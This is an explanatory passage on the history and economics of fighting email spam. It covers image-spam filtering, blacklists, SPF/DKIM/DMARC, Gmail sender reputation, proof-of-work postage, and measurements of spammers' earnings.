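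The experiment didn't test the filter on legitimate mail, so it can't show how many false positives OCR would cause. FuzzyOCR's developer said that screenshots were the only legitimate images likely to trigger it. The word filter was also trained on spam from the researchers' mailboxes but legitimate mail from Enron, so it may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart, which would make the whole filter look better than it was.

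Biggio and colleagues recommended looking for signs of disguise and using OCR only when checks that needed less computation couldn't classify a message. Graham-Cumming had also warned that spammers might overdo their disguises and make their images easier to catch, as had happened with "V1agra" in text.

### What a picture cost the spammer

Spammers could always have made their pictures harder for software to read, but recipients had to be able to read them too. In 2006 some spammers tried fonts so distorted that OCR had little chance of reading them. People could barely read them either, and the fonts soon disappeared, presumably because they brought in few customers. FuzzyOCR's developer argued in a reply to Edge's article that spam pictures are advertisements, and that they become less appealing the more a spammer obscures them. The developer added that captchas, the distorted letters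 that websites use to keep out automated programs, don't need to be appealing, by contrast. People will put up with a captcha to use a website, but they have no such reason to read an advertisement.

How much a spammer could obscure the text in an image depended on the message. A phishing email has to look as though it came from a real bank, so Biggio and colleagues expected phishers to use clean images and thought OCR would remain useful against them.

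Pictures also made messages bigger. McAfee put image spam at three to four times the size of text spam, and IBM found that the average spam message grew from 6 kilobytes in 2005 to more than 10 in 2006. A spammer with limited sending capacity could therefore send fewer messages.

Filters could also check links in the text against lists of known spam sites. Spammers could hide a web address from the filter by putting it inside the picture, but potential customers then often had to type it in by hand, and many would not bother.

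Stock tips avoided this problem because the recipient didn't have to click on anything, as SC Magazine's *Why is my spam in color* noted. In a "pump and dump" scheme, a fraudster buys cheap shares in an obscure company, promotes them, and sells when the price rises. The victim needs only the company's name to buy the shares. According to Threatpost, the overwhelming majority of image spam in 2007 promoted such stocks.

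### Why image spam declined

Marshal's director of product management suggested better filters as a possible cause of the decline in Salek's *The end of image spam* (2007). Spammers' next moves support this. The total amount of spam did not fall, so they had evidently changed methods instead of giving up. Some put their pictures on photo-sharing sites and sent links to them. In Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* (2007), IronPort reported that this method had grown from almost nothing to about 5% of all spam within weeks. Others put the picture inside a PDF file. Symantec saw one PDF campaign target over 30 million people in ten days of June. PDF spam peaked at nearly 20% of all spam, then fell below 1% by the end of August. Both methods moved the picture to a place that filters were not yet searching, which spammers would have had little reason to do if ordinary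 attachments were still getting through.

Another explanation is that stock spam stopped being profitable. On 8 March 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, suspended trading in 35 companies that spammers had promoted (Thomsen, 2007, *Remarks at "Operation Spamalot" Press Conference*). A suspension leaves the fraudster holding shares that nobody can buy. The SEC later cited a 30% drop in financial spam, and Consumerist's *SEC Cracking Down On Stock Spam* (2007) quotes a Symantec report that credited the suspensions.

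Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009), in *The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 and stock spam emails*, studied 41,135 stock spam messages from one person's collection. The average fell from 51.1 messages a day before the SEC's action to 7.6 afterwards. Before the action, a promoted stock gained 1.3% against the market on the day with the most spam, and its trading volume rose by 260%. After the action, neither rose significantly.

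This is good evidence that the scheme became less profitable, but the timing is less convincing. The collection contains only 1,533 messages from January to August 2007. Even if all of them had arrived before 8 March, that would be about 23 a day, compared with about 40 a day in the same months of 2006. Stock spam in this collection had therefore dropped before the SEC acted, while Symantec was recording its highest share of image spam. The collection is one person's mail, which may have been unusual. But the PDF campaigns in June also promoted stocks, so some stock spammers were still operating three months after the suspensions and had changed only the format of their messages.

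Kaspersky offered a third explanation, that spammers found it more effective to send more plain text than to design elaborate pictures. By 2012, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) sent 90% of spam, and internet connections had become much faster, which made both large pictures and plain text easier to send. IBM's figures fit this account. Spam that consisted of little more than a link rose from 60% of the total in early 2007 to around 90% in the second quarter of 2008, and the average message shrank to less than 4 kilobytes.

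IBM's *X-Force 2008 Trend & Risk Report* describes the shutdown in November 2008 of McColo, a Californian hosting company from which spammers controlled botnets around the world. Spam fell to about a quarter of its previous volume. Within days, the remaining spammers had stopped sending images and were using more short plain text. IBM thought they might have been saving bandwidth, or that text was the quickest thing to send. Neither reason explains the collapse of image spam in 2007, when spammers were not short of capacity.

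Better filters probably explain most of that collapse, since spammers moved their pictures elsewhere before giving up on them. The loss of stock profits may help explain why so few went back to using pictures. Sellers of drugs or watches needed customers to visit a website, and a short message with a link was a cheaper way to get them there.

### Brief returns

Image spam came back several times. It reached 13.5% of spam in early October 2008, shortly before the McColo shutdown, and rose again in spring 2009. IBM researchers reported 15–22% at the time, though a later IBM article gives 13% for the end of April. The 2009 pictures mostly advertised drugs. Most had no clickable link and showed a web address made of six digits for the reader to type in.

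The next large wave began on 5 December 2013 and continued almost daily until 16 December, with another burst on 23 December. It also advertised drugs, but this time clicking the picture opened the seller's website. The emails had faint text below the picture, often from Wikipedia, of the kind that spammers had long used to confuse word filters. IBM was surprised to find that the spammers hardly varied their pictures and used the same file for six days on average. IBM suggested that, after five years with little image spam, they were counting on filters being unprepared. A filter that still checked signatures could have blocked each picture after receiving it once.

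## Sender reputation and authentication

Spammers could reword a message or turn it into a picture, but they could not easily hide which computer was delivering it. Every computer on the internet has a numerical IP address. Before a server accepts any mail, it exchanges several packets with the sending computer, and a spammer who gave a false address would normally never receive the replies. Checking the address also takes little computing, because the server can refuse a connection before receiving any of the message. From the late 1990s, many defenders therefore looked at who had sent a message as well as its content.

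### Blacklists

In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of IP addresses that had sent them spam. They soon shared it with other networks, which used it to block all traffic from the listed addresses (Levine, 2010, *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*). That October a colleague, Eric Ziegast, found a way to block only the mail, by publishing the list through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn names such as example.com into IP addresses. He came up with the method while tidying up a mail server's settings, according to Vixie (2008, *History Question*).

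Suppose a computer at 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server that uses a blacklist named bad.example.com. The server reverses the order of the four numbers and looks up 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com. If that name has an entry, the address is on the blacklist and the server refuses the connection. If not, the server accepts the mail and can pass it to other filters.

Most blacklists changed only about once an hour. Some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address in that time, then switched to another address. Others rented botnets, networks of computers that specialists had infected, in at least one case for $3 per computer per month. For $3,000 a month, a spammer could get a thousand addresses at that price, many of them with no record of sending spam. Wong (2005), in a guide to authentication for mail providers, compared blacklisting to whack-a-mole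 with 4.3 billion addresses and cited an estimate that up to one in three computers might be infected.

Internet providers began to block home computers from sending mail directly to other networks. Customers had to send it through the provider's own server, which could limit how much each of them sent. Some spammers got around this when a provider blocked outgoing mail connections but not incoming ones. They sent the outgoing data through a different machine and had a hijacked home computer receive the replies, so the mail appeared to come from that computer.

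Blacklists also blocked innocent senders. An address could pass from a spammer to a new owner, or a single server could carry both spam and legitimate mail. Levine warned that anyone who uses a blacklist entrusts part of their server's management to the blacklist's operator. Some operators shut down their lists by adding every address on the internet, so any server still using one could reject all its mail. To guard against this, servers can check two test addresses, one that a blacklist should always list and one that it should never list.

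### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

A filter could instead keep a list of trusted senders and let their mail through. But the original design of e-mail lets anyone write any address in the "From" line, so a spammer could pretend to be someone on the list. Three authentication standards address this problem using records that the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes in the DNS.

With Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the computer delivering a message is on it. Wong created SPF in 2003 by combining features of two earlier proposals. SPF checks the domain in the return address, which mail servers use to report failed deliveries, but recipients normally look at the "From" line, which can show a different domain.

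DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks the message itself. It grew out of similar designs by Yahoo and Cisco. The sender's server uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text and some of the headers, such as the subject line. The receiving server verifies the signature with a public key from the domain's DNS records. The signature remains valid when another server forwards the message, unless that server changes the signed text.

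*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, connects SPF and DKIM to the address that the recipient sees. A message passes DMARC if it passes either check for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner can also state how receivers should handle messages that fail, and ask for reports about them.

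Suppose a shop with the domain shop.example emails a customer a receipt. The table compares this message with some variations, assuming that the shop, the mailing list and the spammer have all set up their DNS records correctly.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt straight from the shop | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fake receipt from a hijacked computer, with the shop's domain in both addresses | Fail | No signature | Fail |
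| Fake receipt with the spammer's domain in the return address and the shop's in "From" | Pass for the spammer's domain | No signature | Fail |
| Real receipt that the customer's old mailbox forwards unchanged | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Real message that a mailing list passes on with an added footer | Pass for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |
| Spam that openly uses the spammer's own domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |

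The third message would have passed a filter that relied on SPF alone. The fifth is a false positive, a recurring problem for mailing lists. In the last row, the spammer passes every check because the message really came from the domain it lists as its sender.

### Why authentication does not stop spam

Some spammers adopted authentication before most legitimate senders did. In 2004 the security company CipherTrust found that 34% more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF checks, according to *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard* (2004). TechNewsWorld reported that only 31 of the thousand largest US companies were using e-mail authentication at the time.

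Bortzmeyer (2004), in *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts*, called the CipherTrust study very weak. He found few SPF records in his own spam and noted that spammers had little reason to publish them while so few sites checked. The study's comparison could also mislead if CipherTrust counted messages. Most e-mail was spam, so more spam than legitimate mail could pass SPF checks even if a smaller share of it did. eWeek reported that another security company, MX Logic, found SPF records in 10% of spam.

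Passing SPF was only weak evidence that a message was legitimate. Microsoft's *Think SPF is widely deployed?* reports that 94% of the mail that passed SPF was legitimate, compared with 87% of the mail from domains with no SPF record. Microsoft made this comparison after rejecting mail from bad IP addresses.

Seltzer (2005) argued in *Your E-Mail Is Getting a Reputation* that spammers who authenticated were "playing right into our hands". Filters could now track each domain's behavior, and spammers who used a consistent identity were easier to trace and sue.

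A spammer who can register a new domain loses little when the old one gets a bad reputation. Filters can make better use of good reputations, which take time to earn, because authentication stops other senders from benefiting from them by forging the domain. Honest senders usually keep their domains for years, so they have time to earn a good reputation. Wong therefore expected reputation systems to move from listing bad IP addresses to listing good domains. Unknown domains would face stricter filtering until they had sent enough good mail.

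Wong proposed that mailboxes should eventually reject everything from senders without a good reputation. He expected providers to offer such mailboxes by the end of 2005 and spam to end after that.

### Domain reputation at Gmail

Google built a system of this kind for Gmail, which its engineer Taylor described in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006). Each domain has a reputation between 0, if all its mail is spam, and 100, if none of it is (Metro, *Gmail's spam filtering*, 2007). Gmail calculates this from how its filter classified the domain's earlier messages and how often users marked them as spam or legitimate.

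Suppose the filter delivered 960 of a domain's last 1,000 messages and sent 40 to the junk folder. Users then reported 25 of the delivered messages as spam and rescued 15 from the junk folder. That leaves 950 legitimate messages, so a simple version of the calculation would give the domain a reputation of 95.

Metro gives example reputation thresholds of 5 and 80. Gmail would treat mail from a domain scoring below 5 as spam, deliver mail from a domain scoring above 80, and use a statistical filter only for domains in between. Disguised words would therefore make no difference to a message from a domain with a very good or very bad reputation.

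Most domains were easy to classify. Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes Taylor's finding that spam domains had reputation scores clustered around 0, while most good domains scored between 90 and 100. The auction site eBay scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to whitelist it. Many messages from domains with scores in between came from legitimate bulk senders with sloppy habits.

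The system needed to know which domain had really sent each message, and many domains had not yet published SPF records. Gmail handled some of these by guessing whether the delivering computer belonged to the domain. With these guesses, it could authenticate 74% of legitimate mail and about 40% of spam. Metro noted that the paper did not explain what happened to the remaining mail.

Taylor was confident that the domains near 0 deserved their scores, because users would otherwise have moved their messages out of the junk folder. But *The War Against Spam*, a later paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, acknowledged that many users hardly ever looked there. If Gmail wrongly gave a domain a very low score, users might therefore not correct the mistake.

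Google could have sorted the junk folder from the most obvious spam to the most doubtful to encourage users to look for errors. The engineers decided against this because it would also have helped spammers who were testing the filter.

### How spammers got a good reputation

Reputation systems gave spammers a reason to keep changing domains. According to reports that Wong cited in 2005, spammers were registering over a thousand domains a week, mostly with stolen credit cards. Wong expected filters to start treating brand-new domains as suspicious, and spammers to respond by waiting a while before sending from them. Spammers might also buy an expired domain that had a good reputation. Filters could counter this by resetting a domain's reputation whenever it changed hands.

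Spammers could get a good reputation more easily by opening an account with a trusted mail provider. Messages from Gmail passed authentication, and other providers could not block the whole domain without losing a lot of legitimate mail. In May 2006, nearly 4% of the spam that the security company Commtouch tracked came from Gmail addresses, according to *Latest weapons in spam battle are images* (2006). Taylor and colleagues saw this tactic as a response to the growing use of SPF and DKIM.

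Spammers used software to open thousands of such accounts. Google required new users to solve a captcha, but spammers passed the captchas on to people. Some were paid, and others solved them unwittingly to see something on another website.

Wong predicted that botnets would find the password to a computer owner's e-mail account and use it to send spam through the owner's provider, only to people the owner knew. SPF, DKIM and DMARC cannot detect this, because the message does come from the owner's account.

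Mail providers therefore had to watch their own customers, as AI companies now do. They could limit how much each account sent and filter outgoing mail, but outgoing mail was harder to filter than incoming mail. For example, when a message went to another provider, Google often could not find out whether the recipient considered it spam.

### The rules for bulk senders since 2024

Authentication was largely voluntary for years. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of it for mail to Gmail addresses, and the number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk senders, effective February 2024.

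Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as a domain that sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Subdomains count towards the total, and a domain that reaches it once remains a bulk sender permanently. Bulk senders have to:

- use SPF and DKIM, and publish a DMARC record
- match the domain in the "From" line to at least one of the two checks
- let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click
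- keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%, and preferably below 0.1%

If a sender breaks the authentication rules, Gmail can reject its messages or put them in the junk folder. A sender with too many complaints cannot get Google's help with delivery problems until its complaint rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. High complaint rates also make delivery less likely.

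A domain can meet the DMARC requirement without asking receivers to block forgeries of its address, because it can publish a policy that requests no special action when a message fails the DMARC check.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relays Google's later report that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practices. These figures show that many senders complied, but they don't measure how much spam the rules prevented. Spammers can set up authentication too, so some of the missing messages may have been sent again with it. The limit on complaints targets spam more directly.

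PowerDMARC's *Gmail Enforcement 2025* lists similar rules from Apple in 2024 and Microsoft in mid-2025. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) explains that in November 2025 Google began rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules, without changing the rules themselves. Google also enforces its rules faster against new domains, meaning those that have not sent more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts since 1 January 2024. This makes new domains less useful to spammers. In May 2026 the IETF moved an updated version of DMARC onto its standards track, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

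### Small senders and large providers

These rules are harder on small organisations than on large ones. A company that sends 5,000 messages a day reaches the 0.3% limit with 15 complaints. Someone who runs a mail server for a club or a small business may stay below the bulk threshold, but still has to maintain DNS records and build a reputation with very little mail. In a survey by the e-mail company Mailgun, 36.9% of senders did not know about the new requirements, though most bulk senders did. Even professional mailing companies struggled to comply in time, and the providers postponed enforcement, according to Word to the Wise's *Gmail says your unsubscribe "Needs work"*.

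Authentication looks much more widespread when measured by messages than by domains. About a decade after the standards appeared, 91.4% of legitimate mail to Gmail already came from authenticated senders, according to a Google statement that Baxter reposted on a web forum. But when Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2025) examined 12 million domains in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, only 56.5% had published SPF records. Some of the other domains may never send mail, but the gap still suggests that large senders, who account for much of the traffic, adopted authentication more readily than small ones.

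Forwarding and mailing lists still cause false positives. Google does not require DMARC alignment for forwarded or mailing list messages. The 2026 DMARC standard advises domain owners whose users often write to mailing lists not to ask receivers to reject all messages that fail DMARC, according to PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990, and 9991 Replace RFC 7489*.

Reputation systems also favour large mail providers. Gmail can learn about a new sender from the reactions of many users, while a small provider may see only a few of that sender's messages. Google did not publish its reputation scores. Buchheit hoped it would, and a SpamAssassin developer replied that the old blacklists were still the only public reputation data. *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) proposed a system that would let organisations pool what they knew about senders.

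The largest providers can now effectively set the rules for everyone who sends bulk mail. InboxAlly's *What are the 2024 Gmail and Yahoo bulk sender requirements?* reports that Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo handle most consumer and business e-mail. InboxAlly sells services to bulk senders, so its estimate is not independent. But even if Gmail had a much smaller share, few businesses would accept losing all their customers with Gmail addresses. A mistake by one of these providers can cut a sender off from a large part of the public, whereas a sender on an obscure blacklist could still reach most people.

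### Spam today

Spam remains very common, but most of it never reaches an inbox. In 2023 Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Google can count only the spam that it or its users recognise, so more may get through than its figures suggest. The share of all e-mail that is spam can't be calculated from these figures because they leave out the amount of legitimate mail. The 2007 estimate of up to 80% is too old to describe today's traffic.

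Measuring how much spam AI writes is harder still, because the text of a message is not reliable evidence of whether a person or a program wrote it. AI can produce the variety that spammers once struggled to create. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers used five AI models to write phishing messages based on people's public social media posts. On average, only 20–23% of the distinct words in a pair of messages to the same person appeared in both. A filter that looks for near-copies of known spam would have little to match.

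SPF, DKIM and DMARC work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the message. A spammer with a million different messages still needs domains or accounts to send them from. But a convincing AI-written message sent from a hijacked account can pass all three checks and benefit from the owner's good reputation.

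## Charging senders and cutting off spammers' payments

A spammer can replace a blocked address, domain or account because sending e-mail costs almost nothing. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that advertising by post cost at least $250 per thousand letters. Spammers at the time charged less than $80 to send a million e-mails, so a letter cost about 3,000 times as much as a spam message. Defenders have tried to change these economics by charging for each message and by making it harder for spammers to collect money from their customers.

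### Puzzles as postage

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders should spend computing time on each message instead of paying money, an approach called proof of work. The sender's computer would solve a moderately hard puzzle based on the message, and the recipient's computer would check the answer. Most people's computers are idle for much of the day, so a few seconds of work would cost them nothing, but a spammer with millions of messages to send would need to buy more computers.

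Dwork and Naor's version relied on a central authority with a secret key. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, thought a decentralised system would be far more practical. Adam Back had already designed one in May 1997, without knowing about the earlier proposal. His system, described in *Hashcash* (Back, 2002), uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.

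Suppose Alice wants to send a message to Bob. In the version that Goel, Hofman and colleagues (2009) describe in *CentMail*, the two computers take these steps:

1. Alice's mail program writes a line containing a version number, the date, Bob's address and a random number.
2. It computes the hash of this line.
3. If the hash starts with enough zeros, the line is a valid stamp. Otherwise the program changes the random number and tries again.
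4. Alice's program attaches the stamp to the message and sends it.
5. Bob's program computes the hash once and counts the zeros. It also checks that the stamp is recent, has his address on it and has not been used before.

Each digit of the hash can take 16 values, so the chance that the first five are all zero is 1 in 16⁵, or about 1 in a million. Alice's computer therefore needs about a million attempts on average, while Bob's needs only one calculation. A computer that could make 100,000 attempts a second would take about ten seconds. Requiring a sixth zero would make the work 16 times harder. (Back's own version counts binary digits, which allows finer adjustment because each extra zero only doubles the work.)

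Bob's address prevents Alice from reusing the stamp for somebody else, and the date lets Bob's program delete its records of old stamps. However, an attacker could spend a year making stamps for a single day and then use them all at once. Back suggested including something in the stamps that nobody knows in advance, such as that week's winning lottery numbers.

A bigger problem was that some computers were much faster than others. Laurie and Clayton estimated that a puzzle that took ten seconds on a fast desktop computer might take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a pocket computer. Researchers responded with puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies much less between computers than processor speed does. On these puzzles, the slowest machines took only about four times as long as the fastest.

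### How hard the puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton calculated whether any puzzle could be hard enough to stop spammers and still easy enough for everyone else. They estimated that in mid-2004 people sent about 25 billion legitimate messages a day, and spammers sent 47 billion. They assumed that mailing lists, which sent about 40% of the legitimate mail, would be exempt because a list could not realistically solve a puzzle for every subscriber. They divided the remaining legitimate mail by the number of computers on the internet and got an average of about 60 messages a day from each.

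They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each one costs about $1 a day for hardware, electricity and an internet connection. A spammer with 100 machines who wants to make a profit of $100 a day therefore needs each machine to bring in $2 a day. At the market price of 0.005 cents per message, each machine would have to send 40,000 messages a day, which a puzzle taking 2.2 seconds per message would prevent.

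But if the puzzle drove most spammers out of business, the survivors could raise their prices. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per message. At that price, a machine would need to send only 2,000 messages a day, and the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to keep it from sending more. Laurie and Clayton thought advertisers could afford the higher price. If 0.003% of recipients bought something, the advertising would cost $33.33 per sale, and some companies were charging $59.95 for fake medicines that cost $2.50 to make.

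Laurie and Clayton then considered spammers who use hijacked computers. They assumed a million such machines and aimed to reduce spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail. To meet that target, each machine could send no more than 250 messages a day, so each message would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes, to solve.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
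|---|---|---|
| Most messages per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Length of puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with an average honest sender | About 8 times, if spammers buy the fastest machines | About 4 times |
| Honest customers who would exceed the limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |

The last row comes from one weekday's records of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. The percentages are small partly because they are based on the assumption that each customer's computer can work on puzzles all day, but many people switched their computers on shortly before sending mail. When Laurie and Clayton looked at hourly limits instead, they found that the puzzles would inconvenience 5% or 13% of customers, depending on the limit.

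Puzzles might also have made hijacked computers harder to find. Internet providers could spot an infected machine because it sent a lot of mail. A machine that only solved puzzles for a spammer elsewhere would send very little mail, and it could solve them while its processor was otherwise idle.

The calculation assumes that puzzles must stop nearly all spam without help from filters. Back objected that it ignored a proposal to require puzzles only when people first wrote to somebody, which would spare most honest senders. Laurie (2004) replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* that he and Clayton had wanted to test proof of work alone, and that such additions might change the result but would bring many complications.

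### Lower charges for trusted senders

In *Proof of Work can Work*, Liu and Camp (2006) answered Laurie and Clayton by combining puzzles with a reputation system. They cited an estimate by the security company CipherTrust that more than 95% of the mail from previously unseen IP addresses was spam or otherwise malicious. They therefore proposed giving new senders a hard puzzle and trusted senders an easy one.

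In the simpler of their two designs, each message from a new sender requires 350 seconds of work. After 14 messages with no detected spam, the work falls to 10 seconds per message. If the filter detects spam, the sender must again do 350 seconds of work for each of the next 14 messages.

Liu and Camp simulated a filter that recognised 99% of spam and mistook 1% of legitimate messages for spam. Spammers had to do an average of 349 seconds of computing per message, and honest senders 52 seconds. The filter's mistakes caused most of the honest senders' work. Only one legitimate message in a hundred triggered the penalty, a hard puzzle, but the penalty lasted for several messages, so honest senders faced it about an eighth of the time. At 52 seconds per message, a computer could send about 1,660 messages a day. A new sender would need about 80 minutes of computing to send the first 14 messages.

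Levine, the blacklist expert, objected in CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* that spammers would adapt, because they had many hijacked computers and could check which had good reputations before using them. The owners of those computers would then find it hard to send their own mail.

A reader, Matthew Elvey, replied that a typical home computer sends too little mail to earn a reputation worth stealing, and that "Grandma" could still send a message after a six-minute puzzle. Levine answered that Grandma would call to complain about the delay.

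Levine also asked why anyone would bother with puzzles if they still needed all the other defences. A filter that can recognise 99% of spam can simply block it. The best answer is that a puzzle is milder than blocking. A filter has to accept or reject a message from an unknown sender, and a puzzle would give honest newcomers a way to get through. However, proof of work would then only supplement filters and reputation systems, which is much less than its supporters had hoped.

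Even Dwork's opinion of proof of work is unclear. Levine wrote that Dwork had agreed hijacked computers made it unusable, but Clayton, in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, remembered Dwork as entirely positive about it at a 2004 conference.

### Refundable payments and the problem of adoption

Another option was to have senders put up a small bond in real money with each message, which the recipient could claim if the message was spam. *The future of e-mail*, in Computerwoche, describes a similar scheme that Microsoft considered, in which senders could make small credit card payments. The money would go to the recipient, the internet provider or a charity, or back to the sender if the message was not spam.

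A refundable payment avoids one weakness of puzzles because it does not penalize honest people for sending a lot of mail. But Goel and colleagues warned that a spammer who hijacked someone's computer could spend the owner's stamp money on spam or transfer it to himself.

Any kind of postage was also hard to introduce. Senders had no reason to buy stamps if recipients did not check for them, and recipients had no reason to check if hardly anyone used them. A recipient who rejected all unstamped mail would have lost nearly all their mail. Goel and colleagues pointed out that even DomainKeys, the Yahoo design that led to DKIM, was not universal after several years of support from large companies, although it required almost nothing from ordinary users.

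CentMail was meant to give people a reason to join even if no one else had. A sender would get a stamp for each message by giving one cent to charity, and a line at the bottom of the message would tell the recipient about the donation. Many Americans already gave to charity, so they could get stamps for money they would have donated anyway. A $100 donation would pay for messages to 10,000 people. If enough senders joined, recipients could let stamped messages through and filter other mail more strictly.

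Microsoft was large enough to try computational puzzles without waiting for everyone else, and Outlook 2007 became the first widely used mail program to include them. The company also worked on Penny Black, a system of e-mail tickets named after the first postage stamp. Liu (2007) noted in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* that the recipient would have to check each ticket with a central server. Depending on the design, the server's operator might learn who was writing to whom, so Microsoft's competitors would have had good reason not to join.

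### Charging a provider's own users

A company such as Hotmail could charge its own users for sending mail without first persuading the rest of the internet. It controlled their accounts and could close them after complaints. In *Stopping Outgoing Spam*, Goodman and Rounthwaite (2004) calculated how much this would cost a spammer.

Suppose it costs *C* to open an account, each spam message has a probability *p* of causing a complaint, and the provider closes the account after the first one. The account will last for 1/*p* messages on average, so the spammer's cost per message is

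*C* × *p*

Hotmail and Yahoo already required new users to pass a captcha. One of the researchers could solve eight a minute, which at $10 an hour comes to about 2 cents each. Data from another Microsoft service suggested that roughly one spam message in a thousand led to a complaint. A captcha at sign-up therefore cost spammers about 0.002 cents per message. They could still make a profit, since the cheapest spammers charged 0.0025 cents per message and many charged 0.01 cents or more.

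The formula also shows that lowering the daily limit would hardly change the cost per message. If Hotmail halved its limit of 100 messages a day, spammers would need twice as many accounts at any one time, but each account would last about twice as long before someone complained. Doubling the chance of a complaint, however, would double the cost per message.

Goodman and Rounthwaite proposed charging only for the first messages from each account. A spammer's account rarely lasts long, so the spammer would pay for most of its messages, while an honest user might keep an account for years and send most messages for free.

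| Charge | Approximate cost to a spammer per message |
|---|---|
| One captcha at sign-up | 0.002 cents |
| A captcha for every 100 messages, up to the first 1,000 | 0.012 cents |
| A 30-second puzzle for each of the first 1,000 messages | 0.06 cents |
| A one-off payment of $1 | 0.05 cents |

If the provider required captchas forever, the cost in the second row would rise only to 0.02 cents. An honest user who sent 10,000 messages would pay the equivalent of 0.002 cents for each, a sixth of what the spammer pays. The puzzles could run in the background for about eight hours after sign-up. All these figures depend on a complaint closing the account, or at least making its owner start paying again.

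Complaints were slow and awkward to make, so the researchers proposed a standard "report spam" button that would send the full message to the provider it came from. The provider should not tell the spammer who had complained, because some spammers already removed likely complainers from their lists, which made their accounts last longer.

Charging outgoing senders worked better in practice than postage between providers. In *90% less spam in Hotmail, 15% less spam on the Internet*, Microsoft reported that it had cut the spam sent from Hotmail by 75% in a year. It attributed the drop to several measures, including a reputation for each account. An account's reputation rose when, for example, people replied to its messages, and fell when many of its messages could not be delivered. Hotmail stopped accounts with bad reputations from sending mail. Microsoft did not measure each change separately,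 so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from charges.

Spammers kept abusing these services. A post on Microsoft's site says that botnets were signing up for free Hotmail accounts. The post was a response to news that the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus had ranked Microsoft fifth among the worst spam-friendly providers.

A captcha also stops taking up human time if software can solve it. Internet News' *Gmail* reported a sudden increase in spam from Gmail, which the filter company Roaring Penguin attributed to spammers' software reading Google's captchas. Spam from Hotmail and Yahoo stayed flat over the same three weeks. Camp and Liu (2012) argued in *Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work* that captchas were a form of proof of work, so the idea had succeeded under another name, but that success lasts only while computers are bad at solving captchas.

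### What a spam campaign earned

To work out what charge would stop spammers, defenders needed to know how much spammers earned per message. Estimates varied widely. An IBM researcher claimed that the Storm botnet alone was bringing in "millions and millions of dollars every day".

Kanich and colleagues measured Storm's sales by infiltrating it. Storm's operators sent orders through some of their hijacked computers, which passed them to others that did the mailing. The researchers infected eight of their own computers, and Storm began using them to pass on orders. The researchers then changed the web addresses in the spam so that anyone who clicked would reach their own copy of the spammers' pharmacy. The site let visitors fill a shopping basket but showed an error message when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

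| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, March–April 2008 | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

About one message in 12.4 million led to a sale. Most messages never reached a mail server, and filters removed many of the rest. Of the pharmacy messages sent to the researchers' test accounts, none reached an inbox at Hotmail and about 7 in 100,000 did at Gmail.

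The 28 orders would have brought in about $2,700, or roughly $8 per million messages. A seller who hired a spammer at $80 per million would have paid ten times that. Storm's operators must have had much lower costs, perhaps because they were running the campaign themselves. If an affiliate program paid them the usual commission of 40–50%, they would have kept only $3–4 per million.

The researchers had intercepted only a small part of Storm's spam. Buytaert's *Spamalytics* relays a BBC report that put the revenue of big spam networks at over $3.5 million a year. That is a good income for a small criminal group, though far below millions of dollars a day. Any such projection is very uncertain because it is based on just 28 sales in one campaign, and the researchers could not check whether those 28 people would have completed their purchases.

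### The charge that would cancel the income

An income of $8 per million messages is 0.0008 cents per message, so a tiny charge would have wiped it out. Goodman and Rounthwaite estimated that a captcha at sign-up would cost 0.002 cents per message, more than twice that income. CircleID (2008) quotes the study's conclusion that spammers are "economically susceptible to new defenses".

At Laurie and Clayton's estimate of $1 a day for a computer, the same 0.0008 cents pays for about 0.7 seconds of puzzle-solving. Their 43-second puzzle was much longer partly because they had assumed that 0.003% of recipients would buy something, which is about 370 times the rate in the Storm campaign.

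Hijacked computers weaken this result, because the spammer does not pay the full cost of the work.

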